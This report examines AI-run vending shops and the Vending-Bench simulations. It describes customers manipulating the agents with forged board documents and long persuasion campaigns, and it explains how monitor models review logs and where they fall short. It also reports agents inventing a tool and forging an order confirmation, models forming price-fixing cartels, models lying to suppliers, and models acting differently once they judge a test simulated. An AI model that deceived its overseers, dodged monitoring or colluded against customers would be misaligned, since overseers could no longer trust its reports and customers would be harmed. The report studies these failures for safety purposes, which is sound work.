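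After arriving with the new version, Cash ended the free sale. "I've stopped the free promotion," it wrote, and said it would wait for sales and monitor revenue. This is the clearest case in the public record of the chief executive reversing one of Claudius's bad decisions. However, Claudius had made that decision before it had a manager, and no one knows whether the newer model would have ended the sale without one.

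Long then gave Claudius forged documents from a supposed board of directors. According to the documents, the board had suspended Cash's power to make decisions and ordered a "temporary suspension of all for-profit vending activities". Claudius passed this on to Cash. Wilkins writes that Cash resisted somewhat but eventually gave way, and Claudius made everything free again. No one stepped in this time, and the test ended soon afterwards.

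The forgery was hard for Cash to handle because it targeted Cash's right to object. An ordinary discount request would have left the decision to Cash. With the board papers, Cash first had to decide that they were fake, and until it did, obeying its superiors meant giving up control of prices. A message to Andon Labs would have settled whether the board existed, and the agent that held the Happy Hour had got out of trouble by writing to the company.

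### How much the newsroom shop lost

Published figures for the newsroom shop's loss differ. The headline of Stern's article, which NextDraft reproduces, gives the loss as "hundreds of dollars". PYMNTS reports that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, as does Toohey (2025) in the 18 December Boing Boing post *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*. Wilkins reports that Claudius was about $1,000 in debt.

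Part of the difference comes from the starting balance. If the shop lost a little over $1,000, it used up the $1,000 it was given and ended slightly below zero. If it ended $1,000 in debt, it lost about $2,000. "In the red" and "in debt" could each refer to the change since the start or to the final balance, and none of these sources includes the shop's books.

The shop most likely lost a little over $1,000 in total. That fits Toohey's headline and one sense of the phrase he and PYMNTS use, and a headline writer might have rounded it down to "hundreds of dollars." The agreement among the three later accounts adds little confidence, because they all appear to rely on the Journal's reporting. Anthropic's original instructions told Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, so by that standard the shop would be bankrupt on either reading.

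None of the accounts splits the $1,000 loss between the two versions of the shop, so it can't be treated as the cost of Cash's mistakes. Much of it probably came from the first version, since the PlayStation was the most expensive item reported and, according to the passage in NextDraft, Claudius gave it away "within days".

### Comparing the two versions

The second version introduced both a better model and a manager, Cash, so the newsroom could have isolated Cash's contribution only by also running the new model alone, and ideally the old model with a manager. The second version also let Claudius spend more without asking a person, and the journalists had a week's practice before they met it. The better model should have made Claudius harder to fool, while the higher spending limit and the journalists' experience should have made it easier to exploit.

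The newsroom also didn't measure how hard each version was to fool. Long needed 140 messages to get the first free sale and used forged documents to get the second. The version with Cash might have been tougher, or she might have thought of a quicker method. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the result represented "enormous progress", according to Wilkins. The newsroom test can't confirm or refute this, because it ran each version only once, with a changing group of attackers.

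Even without a comparison, the test shows that adding a manager agent does not make such a shop safe from a determined customer. The shop had the better model and a chief executive, and it still gave its stock away after one reporter produced forged papers. The test provides little evidence about how often an ordinary customer would succeed.

### What the chief executive had to go on

In the newsroom, Claudius told Cash about the board's supposed decision after hearing of it from Long. As with the discounts in Anthropic's shop, Cash got the account from an agent that the customer had already persuaded. A manager that doesn't see the customer's own messages can't tell how hard the customer had to push.

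The onion contract is an exception, since Cash dealt with the engineer directly. Nothing prompted Cash to consider the law or the risk, and the legal point came from an employee who intervened. In the guard's case, there is no sign that Cash heard about the offer. When Cash did know about a proposal, it had to judge it mostly from the words of people and agents who already favoured it.

Cash would have needed to do more than question Claudius more closely. Andon Labs describes an agent running on GPT-5 that claimed to have a tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. Backlund suspected that the tool didn't exist and asked about it repeatedly, but the agent invented a name and a detailed list of inputs for it. Even when Backlund raised the possibility of shutting the system down, the agent offered only to stop using the tool and did not admit to inventing it. Andon Labs says that most false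 statements by its agents are unintentional, for example because the correct information has dropped out of the context window. But a manager that relies on the worker's answers will be misled either way.

The language models that monitor Andon Labs' agents in real time have the same difficulty, since they often can't tell from a short stretch of messages whether an agent's statement is true. To partly address this, the company has another model review much longer stretches of the record later, which helps find patterns of misbehaviour but comes too late to stop a particular sale.

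A manager agent would do better with information that neither the customer nor the worker could change. For the MacBooks, that would have been a unique identifier for each Slack user; for the Happy Hour, a bank balance that did not count Ben's credit as cash; and for the forged papers, a fixed list of the people allowed to change the chief executive's powers. These checks would help a manager built on any model, though one that shares the worker's tendencies may be less likely to use them.

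The table lists the incidents with the agent responsible, any review by a manager agent, and whatever put an end to the problem.

| Incident | Who made the mistake | Did a manager agent review it? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion contract, Anthropic | Claudius saw no problem; Cash wrote the terms | Yes, and Cash backed it | An employee who knew about the 1958 Act |
| Guard at $10 an hour, Anthropic | Claudius | No sign of it | An employee's objection |
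| Vote for chief executive, Anthropic | Claudius | No, Cash was not yet in the job | The project's overseers, or the winner's resignation |
| $1 Happy Hour, Andon Labs | An agent on Claude Sonnet 4 | Unknown | A question about the finances, then an appeal to Andon Labs |
| MacBooks for $5, Andon Labs | An unnamed agent | Unknown | The person who had to complete the purchase |
| Email to MIT, Andon Labs | An agent on Claude Sonnet 4 | Unknown | The person who screened outgoing email |
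| First free sale, newsroom | Claudius | Not when it began | Cash, after the upgrade |
| PlayStation 5, wine and fish, newsroom | Claudius | Probably not | Nothing; Claudius gave them away |
| Forged board papers, newsroom | Claudius, then Cash | Yes, and Cash gave way | Nothing before the test ended |

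## What do the agents' messages to each other show about their aims?

Seymour Cash and Claudius wrote to each other at greater length and with less restraint than either wrote to customers. None of the messages that Anthropic and Andon Labs have published shows them working toward different ends. The two copies talked each other into the same strange state, sometimes overnight. People read only some of the messages and had other language models read much of the rest, so the lack of open conflict is weaker evidence of shared aims than it seems.

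### Who read the logs

The agents talked in Slack, where staff could scroll through their messages. Backlund told Latent Space that the team was in effect using Slack as a database. But Slack didn't include the agents' reasoning or most of their tool use.

Andon Labs left the rest to language models. Overseer models monitored the agents in real time for clear misalignment or obviously harmful content, reading only short stretches of messages to save money. For later reviews, staff exported an agent's history to text files and gave them to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Each file was as long as that model could read at once.

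This arrangement is better at catching misconduct contained in one message than misconduct spread over several. An overseer can identify a threatening email from that message alone. It would struggle with a worker that gave its manager a slightly misleading account on Monday and relied on that account on Thursday. The later review could connect the two messages only if both were in the same file and the reviewing model identified why they mattered.

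To learn what the agents were aiming at, Andon Labs also scheduled a daily message asking each one to reflect on its goals and actions. It read the agents' supposedly private notes and instructed reasoning models to summarise their reasoning, because some would otherwise reason internally and produce only tool calls. Andon Labs acknowledged that a more capable model might realise that people read the summaries and leave its real motives out of them.

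Petersson told Latent Space that the team also once converted all the logs into vectors, lists of numbers that place messages with similar meanings close together, and had a language model label the clusters. One cluster was given labels such as "religious" and "existential". This is a good way to find out what agents often talk about, but a single act of disobedience would not stand out among thousands of ordinary messages about snacks.

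In August 2025, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the monitoring had found nothing concerning. But in a report published that month, Andon Labs described several cases that resembled intentional deception and said the chief executive agent's grand language was concerning.

### Task, conduct and ends

Two copies of a model can differ in their tasks, their conduct, or their aims, and these differences are easy to confuse. An agent's task is the job its instructions give it. Its conduct is how it does the job, such as how strict or emphatic it is. Its aim is the outcome it keeps working toward, even when its instructions point elsewhere or somebody tells it to stop. In an ordinary shop, a cheerful cashier and a stern auditor differ in task and conduct but may both want the shop to do well, while a cashier who steals from the till has a different aim.

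Cash and Claudius were given different tasks, but both were instructed to make money for the same business. At first, Cash was strict and Claudius kept asking it to go easy on customers.

Those requests are the best evidence that Claudius and Cash had different aims. Claudius repeatedly argued against Cash's margins, which suggests that it cared more about pleasing customers than about profit. But it did take those requests to Cash. Andon Labs reports that its chief executive agent worked beside two operations agents for months, and that it saw no case of an operations agent trying to overrule or sidestep the chief executive's decisions. Claudius could have tried, since it dealt with customers in threads that Cash did not necessarily follow.

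A rough calculation shows how much evasion is compatible with this clean record. If Cash refused 100 requests and Claudius had a 3 percent chance of evading each refusal, the probability of it obeying all 100 would be 0.97^100, or just under one in twenty. So the true rate of evasion was probably below 3 percent, provided that the people and models reading the logs would have noticed every evasion. If they would have noticed only half, the rate could be as high as 6 percent. The count of more than one hundred refusals comes from Anthropic's December post and the clean record from Andon Labs' August report, so the two don't cover exactly the same months. Cash also granted most requests, which left Claudius with little reason to bypass it.

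Backlund told Latent Space about a later incident that looks like disobedience. By 2026, the agents could order from Amazon through a web browser. Cash told Claudius not to buy a certain item and to step away, saying that Cash had full control of the situation. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until it was too late. Its note that it had just ordered the item appeared directly below Cash's instruction not to buy it. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its instructions, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

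Backlund attributed the exchange to timing, although in the Slack channel alone it looked like a direct order and a cheerful refusal to obey it. He did not describe the two earlier occasions that Cash mentioned. They may have been similar accidents or real disobedience, or Cash may have made them up.

### Talk of empire, and a home-made board

Cash, the chief executive agent, used language that sounds more like evidence of a separate aim than anything Claudius wrote. Andon Labs says Cash sometimes used words such as "empire" and "nuclear", and that this was the only concerning behaviour related to power-seeking the company had seen.

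At least one of the words, "empire", came from the people who wrote the prompt. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that they had prompted the chief executive to build a vending empire and to be an evil, super-efficient boss, so it was following its instructions when it signed off by urging its employee to build the empire. "Nuclear" may be a habit of the Claude models. In the Vending-Bench simulation, a Claude model with no manager threatened a supplier with what Backlund remembered as an "ultimate thermonuclear" filing in a small claims court.

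Andon Labs found no actions that matched what the agents said. Its agents often tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as any business might. It saw no agent try to collect sensitive information about customers, refuse maintenance or resist being shut down. This is reassuring, but the agents had few chances to do much harm in 2025, when people screened their outgoing email and completed their purchases.

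The agent that set up its own board, with a customer as chairman, changed who was in charge, at least on paper. Andon Labs mentions this in a single sentence, as an example of how far its agents went to please customers, and a wish to please is the more likely explanation. A board sits above management, so an agent that wanted more power would gain little by giving a customer the top seat. The appointment makes more sense as a compliment, because chairman is about the highest title a small shop can give.

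The incident would look different if the agent had a chief executive, because a board can overrule a chief executive. Andon Labs does not report whether the agent had one, what the customer had said beforehand, or whether the board ever decided anything. But even a board set up as a compliment could do damage. In The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, Cash gave up control of prices because of a board that a reporter had invented.

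### The night-long chats

Andon Labs uses "escalation" for the tendency of models to reason and write in more and more exaggerated language as they respond to each other or to their own earlier text. It found the effect strongest between agents.

In a mild example, a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, and the operations agent announced that it was researching a partnership with a gym. It credited the customer with a breakthrough, said the idea could bring in more than $500 a month with "zero risk", and promised a proposal within two hours. The $500 was a guess, since the agent had only just announced its research into prices. The chief executive agent repeated the figure and the claim about risk, said they amounted to a transformation of the empire, and added that the approach would extend to other premium services. As the manager, it should have asked where the number came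 from, but it used the number to justify an expansion.

A more extreme example comes from Anthropic's shop, where staff sometimes woke up to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In the exchange that Anthropic published, Cash proclaims "eternal transcendence" and an "ultimate final achievement", and reports that in 12 hours and 47 minutes the business went from nothing to $527, plus an infinite pipeline of future business on four continents. Claudius replies that this is the absolute pinnacle of achievement, repeats Cash's phrases with tick marks beside them, and lists the results, including 27 notes that chronicle the journey.

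The $527 may have been real, since it is in line with the $408.75 that Cash had praised as a good day's revenue. But the business did not operate on four continents. It had shops in only three cities, in the United States and Britain. Both agents also kept announcing that the conversation was over, with Cash calling its achievement final and Claudius offering a final response and a final confirmation. Each announcement gave the other agent something new to congratulate. Backlund told Latent Space that on some mornings the two had been sending each other endless emojis, which used up tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

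The third example arose without a second agent. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and its staff once failed to respond for a while as customers were asking for their money. The chief executive agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, escalated this into what Andon Labs calls a nuclear payment crisis. The published passage is part of the agent's reasoning, stamped 7:09 p.m. It mentions that a payment task was blocked and that nobody had answered for more than thirty minutes. Using capitals, skulls and lightning bolts, the agent concluded that payment processing was impossible to restore, that customer operations were annihilated and that the empire's foundation was gone.

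The agent also created many notes and tasks in the same style, which Andon Labs describes as practically meaningless. A sensible manager would have told the customers that refunds had to wait until a person was available, and perhaps messaged the staff once more. The blocked task was number 442, which suggests a very long list for a snack business if the agent numbered its tasks in order.

Something similar had happened earlier to a single agent in Vending-Bench. Petersson told Latent Space that an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its failing business and save its remaining money. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the daily fee of $2, which the agent reported to the FBI as cybercrime. The simulation wasn't programmed to reply as the FBI, and the agent's messages grew more urgent and switched to capitals. As in the payment crisis, the agent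 asked for help, got no reply, and had only its own last message to respond to.

### How the language builds up

A language model writes text that fits what is already in its context window. When Cash sends a message full of capitals and praise, it becomes the latest text in Claudius's context. A flat reply such as "noted" would fit badly with that message, and would be slightly rude for a model trained to be agreeable. So Claudius answers in kind or goes slightly further, and Cash then responds to that answer in the same way. The messages can therefore become more effusive without either agent having a goal for the conversation.

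*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, compares two Claudes in conversation to an AI that keeps recreating its own picture, so that tiny biases add up. If messages could be scored for how grand they were, and each reply scored 5 percent higher than the message it answered, the score would be 4.3 times its starting level after 30 replies and more than 130 times after 100. If each reply scored 5 percent lower, the score would fall to about a fifth of its starting level within 30 replies. Nobody has measured the shop's messages this way, and real language can't grow grander forever. But the example shows how a tendency too slight to notice in a short exchange can dominate a conversation that lasts all night, and why a fairly small change in the agents' behaviour might be enough to stop it.

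Customers normally interrupt the escalation with requests and complaints unrelated to the other agent's last message, but few of them write at three in the morning. An agent working alone can escalate too, since it rereads its own earlier reasoning. Notes make this worse because they remain after the conversation has left the context window. An agent that reads 27 notes about its ultimate journey the next day starts out more escalated than it did the day before.

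Andon Labs says that in extreme cases the language creates so much urgency that agents stop using their tools efficiently. Long stretches of slogans probably contribute too, by taking up space in the context window that stock levels and open orders would otherwise occupy. A recent history of one proclamation after another probably also makes an agent more likely to write another than to search for a supplier. Using a tool would have helped calm the exchange, because a tool returns a fact from outside the conversation.

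Anthropic says that more aggressive prompting eventually dealt with Cash's habit of rambling about spiritual matters all night. It has not published the new prompts or counted the night-long chats before and after the change. The move to Sonnet 4.5 may also have helped.

### The same drift without a shop

Anthropic had seen something like this before the shop had a chief executive. The system card for its Claude 4 models, a long report on their testing released in May 2025, describes 200 conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that had no task and talked for 30 turns. The copies moved from philosophy to lavish mutual thanks, and then to spiritual themes, emojis, and messages that consisted of silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation,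 about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. In one conversation the copies used a spiral emoji 2,725 times.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk magazine, an Anthropic researcher who set up such experiments said he had built software to sort the conversations by topic and mood. He was struck that essentially all of them followed the same path, differing only in flavour and in exactly where they ended.

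Another result in the system card bears directly on the shop. Anthropic gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and had an automated auditor test how it behaved. Even then, the model reached the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of the interactions. In one of these, it began by laying out a plan for criminal computer networks and ended by writing Buddhist phrases. So the model does not reliably keep to the role in its prompt over a long conversation, even when that role has nothing to do with spirituality.

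In the other, Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation at any time. They discussed consciousness, thanked each other and stopped after about seven turns, typically without reaching the spiritual stage. They could have continued, which suggests that copies that reached that stage when they couldn't leave had drifted into it rather than aimed for it. If phase two kept the Vending-Bench software's reminder to carry on after any turn without a tool call, Cash and Claudius could not easily have stopped talking either.

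Anthropic says only that the shop agents' night-long chats might remind some readers of the bliss state. Both sets of conversations include mutual praise, emojis and the word "eternal", but the comparison is imperfect. The shop agents ran on Sonnet 4 and its successor rather than Opus 4. They also used business terms such as revenue, pipelines and metrics when they wrote about transcendence, while the Opus copies wrote about the unity of the cosmos.

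Later Claude models tend toward other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists the most common topic when two copies of each model talk freely for 30 turns. For Sonnet 4 it was consciousness, in about 72 percent of conversations, compared with about 35 percent for Opus 4. The shop's chief executive in the summer of 2025 therefore ran on a model unusually inclined to discuss consciousness. For Opus 4.6 the most common topic was performativity, roughly whether what the models say is a performance, and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself. The digest doesn't list Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't show whether the new model helped to end the night-long chats.

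### Back to being assistants

The founders think the night-long chats and Cash's growing leniency had the same cause. When Latent Space's interviewer asked why Cash had gone from a tough boss to one that agreed with Claudius, Petersson said he did not know but offered a hypothesis. He suggested that both agents are still, underneath, the helpful assistants they were trained to be, however hard the prompt pushes them to be something else. In his account, when they talk to each other for hours, their context fills with each other's messages instead of outside information, and they revert to being helpful assistants.

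The setup explains the leniency well. The chief executive's instructions stayed the same length while the conversation grew, so they made up a shrinking share of what the model read. Meanwhile, Claudius kept giving it reasons to be kind to a particular customer. Two models trained to be agreeable would also be likely to agree with each other.

That explanation is less convincing for the grand language, since assistants do not normally tell their users that they have achieved infinity. Here the role seems to have had a lasting effect, as Cash kept talking about an empire long after it had stopped insisting on margins. Cash stopped doing the unpleasant part of the job, which was saying no, and a prompt can give a model a boss's phrases much more easily than a boss's willingness to disappoint people.

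### Did the copies have separate aims?

One explanation for the lack of conflict is that the two roles never gave the copies different goals. The instructions told both to make money, and the copies became more alike over time. The agents' deceptions also fit this explanation. Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found consisted of an agent making something up to please a customer. Backlund described one case to The Cognitive Revolution in which an agent had falsely said it had placed an order, to keep a customer happy. When staff asked for the confirmation, the agent wrote an email that looked like one, sent it to itself and forwarded it to them as proof.

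The same example supports a second explanation, that the logs are too limited to show separate aims. An agent that can forge an order confirmation can also leave a false record for an overseer that reads a few messages at a time. The companies have published only a handful of the agents' exchanges, and Backlund thinks the team misses things. The monitoring may also have changed the agents' behavior, since having to reflect on its goals every day regularly steers an agent back toward them. Petersson said that Andon Labs had started to experiment with blocking some replies and letting a trusted model edit others before they went out, so the messages in some of its shops may not be entirely the agents' own.

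For Cash and Claudius, the first explanation is more likely. Hiding a separate aim for months takes discretion, and these two posted streams of emojis and proclamations in a channel that staff could read. But the shop was a weak test, because nothing in their instructions set one copy's interests against the other's. Another kind of divergence is also possible. If Claudius valued pleasing customers above profit and Cash came to agree, both agents moved away from what Anthropic and Andon Labs had asked for while still sharing the same aims. Someone who checked the logs only for quarrels between the agents would miss this.

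The most useful unpublished evidence is what Claudius did after each of Cash's refusals. It may have just told the customer no, or it may have gone back to Cash to request a refund or store credit for the same person, which Cash was more willing to grant. Claudius would then have got its way without overruling Cash, the chief executive, who would have approved every step.

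## How do AI sellers behave when they compete or have no fixed boss?

AI sellers that each keep their own earnings often agree with rivals to fix prices, and some then break the agreement. Seymour Cash and Claudius had little reason to do either, because they worked for one business with one balance. Most of the evidence on competing sellers comes from Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation in which every agent has its own balance. The AI Village, run by AI Digest, is a smaller and messier source in which agents from several companies pursue goals in public and talk in a shared chat.

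### One machine for a simulated year

The Arena grew out of Vending-Bench, in which one agent runs one vending machine alone. The first version, described in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), gave the agent $500 and charged it a $2 daily fee. The agent looked up wholesalers with a search engine, ordered by email and waited a few days for the goods. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, drawing on search results about the real companies. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score was its net worth, which included cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

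A formula determined how much customers bought. For each product, GPT-4o set a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by one percent. If a can has a reference price of $2, normal sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20 percent to $2.40 cuts sales by 30 percent to 7 cans. If each can costs the agent $1, its daily profit is $10 at the lower price and $9.80 at the higher one. A seller with no rivals can therefore get a price somewhat wrong without losing much profit.

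The agent had no boss, but it managed a sub-agent. It could not stock the machine or collect the cash itself, so it gave written instructions to the sub-agent, which had the tools for those jobs, and could ask afterwards what the sub-agent had done. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked often, while other models generally assigned a task and didn't follow up. Sonnet also did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours.

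Sonnet checked on its sub-agent but still made errors of its own. In its shortest run, it treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it told the sub-agent to stock goods that weren't there. Every model had runs that failed in similar ways. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up, which suggests that the agents weren't simply forgetting things.

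The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. According to its system prompt, it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff, which will give it no help, and only the final bank balance counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

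On the solo leaderboard in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also lists results on its *Vending-Bench 2* page, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

### Several machines at one location

In the Arena, several agents each run their own vending machine at the same location for the same simulated year. They can email each other, trade goods and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so price matters far more than it does for a seller with no rivals.

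An invented example shows why agents would want to fix prices and why they would cheat. Three machines sell the same cola, which costs each owner $1 a can. Ninety customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly if the prices match. If all three charge $2.50, each sells 30 cans and makes $45 a day. An agent that drops its price to $2.40 sells all 90 cans and makes $126, while the other two make nothing. If they retaliate until all three charge $1.10, each makes $3 a day.

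Cheating therefore earns an extra $81 on the first day and costs $42 on each day of the price war that follows, so by the second day of the war the cheat has lost more than it gained. An agreement is worth keeping when many days are left and the others are likely to retaliate. The threat of retaliation weakens near the end of the year and disappears on the last day.

### Cartels among the Claude models

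Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in early 2026. Its rivals were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model, Opus 4.5, according to Inc., and Claude World, a site devoted to the Claude models, reports that it recruited all three. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude praised its own "pricing coordination".

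Opus 4.6 exploited its rivals while it was cooperating with them. It sent them to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. When some of them ran desperately short of stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a large markup. It also lied to suppliers. It told one that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, although it was also buying elsewhere, and got a 40 percent discount. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successes.

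Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception or power-seeking seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one case it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent after agreeing to a deal. It frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they went below the agreed price, and it told one that it and a partner had "far deeper reserves".

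In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, partly because it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped. It called this "premium positioning". It was also easily defrauded. It wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a "membership".

The next Claude model, Fable 5, returned to the earlier habits. In the five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make a rival depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

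Five games are too few to judge reliably how often a model colludes, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in a different, internal business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but far from certain. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose deals. Andon Labs found that this explains only part of the gap, because Fable 5's rate of coordination emails was still more than double Opus 4.8's after adjusting for the total number sent.

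The colluders did not necessarily win. Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in the Arena, and GPT-5.5, which turned down every invitation to collude, did well. GPT-5.5 had also beaten Opus 4.7 in April, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relies on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On the solo leaderboard, Opus 4.7 ranks above GPT-5.5, with $10,937 to $7,524. Staying out of a cartel can be profitable because a seller that charges slightly less than the agreed price gets the cartel's customers. GPT-5.5's result fits that explanation, but the model may also have been better at reacting to rivals for other reasons.

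### Broken truces, and a round without cartels

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a vending simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began to coordinate after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

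Opus 5 broke the most truces, 11 across all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts would be more informative alongside the number of truces each agent made, since an agent that makes more truces has more to break. Opus 5 also proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It noted at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved toward similar deals, proposing to divide up the products or set minimum prices.

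Vending Times reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance of the three, at $11,182. That figure matches the model's solo average on Andon Labs' leaderboard to the dollar, so it can't show who won in the Arena.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on the latest round, four Arena games that the three models played in September. Unlike in earlier rounds, none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

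| Model | Alone (average of six runs) | Arena (average of four games) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models earned less when they had competitors nearby, as expected. Opus 5.5's earnings fell the least, which moved it slightly ahead of Grok 4.7, but a $164 gap over four games is very little evidence that it is the better seller.

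The three still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and had been refused a price of $1.00, but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The competing supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes.

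The models that behaved best toward their rivals were still dishonest with their suppliers, and all three would have passed a test for cartels alone.

### Did any of them compete against a copy?

Each machine in the line-ups above ran on a different model, so none of them shows how two copies of one model behave when their interests conflict. The closest cases had two Claude models at one location: Opus 4.6 and 4.5, Opus 4.8 and 4.7, and Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. These are successive models from one company and may share habits from similar training, but they have different weights, so they aren't copies as Cash and Claudius were.

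The agents also wrote to each other under human names, with GPT-5.2, for example, appearing as Owen Johnson. A Claude model could perhaps have guessed from an email's style that another Claude had written it, but not from the name. Opus 4.6 brought Opus 4.5 into its cartel while recruiting everyone at the location, so the deal isn't evidence that it favored another Claude model.

In the June games, only Fable 5 proposed cartels and GPT-5.5 never accepted, so any that formed must have been between the two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. This looks like a shared weakness, in which one Claude proposes something improper and another agrees, much as Cash agreed to the onion contract. But there were only five games, and Opus 4.8 had made similar deals before Fable 5 came along, so it may simply tend to accept offers from anyone.

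The Arena shows how easily two copies of a model could come to have different aims. Each agent's instructions are to increase its own balance, so two copies would compete for customers.

### What a simulation can prove

The Arena's agents often know they are in a simulation. Opus 4.8 reasoned that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim" before it joined a cartel. Fable 5 thought it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered it, describing a possible deal as market stabilisation that would give it "plausible deniability".

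That awareness makes it hard to predict from the Arena how often the same models would fix prices in a real market. A model that colludes because it thinks nobody gets hurt might refuse when real customers would pay the higher price. Awareness can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 4.8 once decided against a deal because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it behaved well to avoid a penalty that might be built into the simulation. A model with that motive could behave worse where it expected no penalty.

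Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News, as quoted by Futurism, that models used to be in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" and now have a good grasp of their situation. Claudius fit the first description in 2025, when it told customers that it would deliver their orders in a blazer. But an agent with a better grasp of its situation could still mistake a real shop for a test and treat its customers accordingly. It might notice, for example, that Andon Labs' real shops also used the name Vendings and Stuff, or that Claudius's emails did not reach the outside world.

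The simulation is much better evidence of what the models can do and will consider. Nobody taught Opus 4.6 how to run a cartel, but it devised one, recruited members and raised prices using ordinary email. In a talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, Petersson described this as misbehaviour without an instruction to misbehave. He said the original benchmark was not meant to look for misconduct.

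The prompt helps explain why a model would be tempted to fix prices, but the models differed in how they responded. Futurism's headline describes the agents as having been told to maximise profits at all costs. If the prompt says that only the balance matters, an agent that fixes prices is arguably doing what it was asked, just as a person who lies in a board game about betrayal is only playing it. That would be a good defence if the agents treated the contest purely as a game, but some of them did not. Opus 5 recognised the legal problem and Fable 5 the ethical one, and both went on to pursue similar deals. Opus 5.5 also had a balance to maximise, and it rejected collusion about thirty times.

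Fable 5 refused to do some things, including insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to do them. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits depend on how easily somebody could detect an act rather than how much harm it does, since a quiet understanding about prices is harder to spot than outright fraud. It warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If this explanation is right, the acts a worker was willing to commit would be the ones a manager was least likely to learn about from the worker's reports.

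### Competing shops in the AI Village

The AI Village tests agents on real websites with real buyers, not in a simulation. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini competed to make the most profit from a merchandise store. They had no manager, but Adam, one of the organisers, set the goal and sometimes stepped in, and the public could write to them in the chat.

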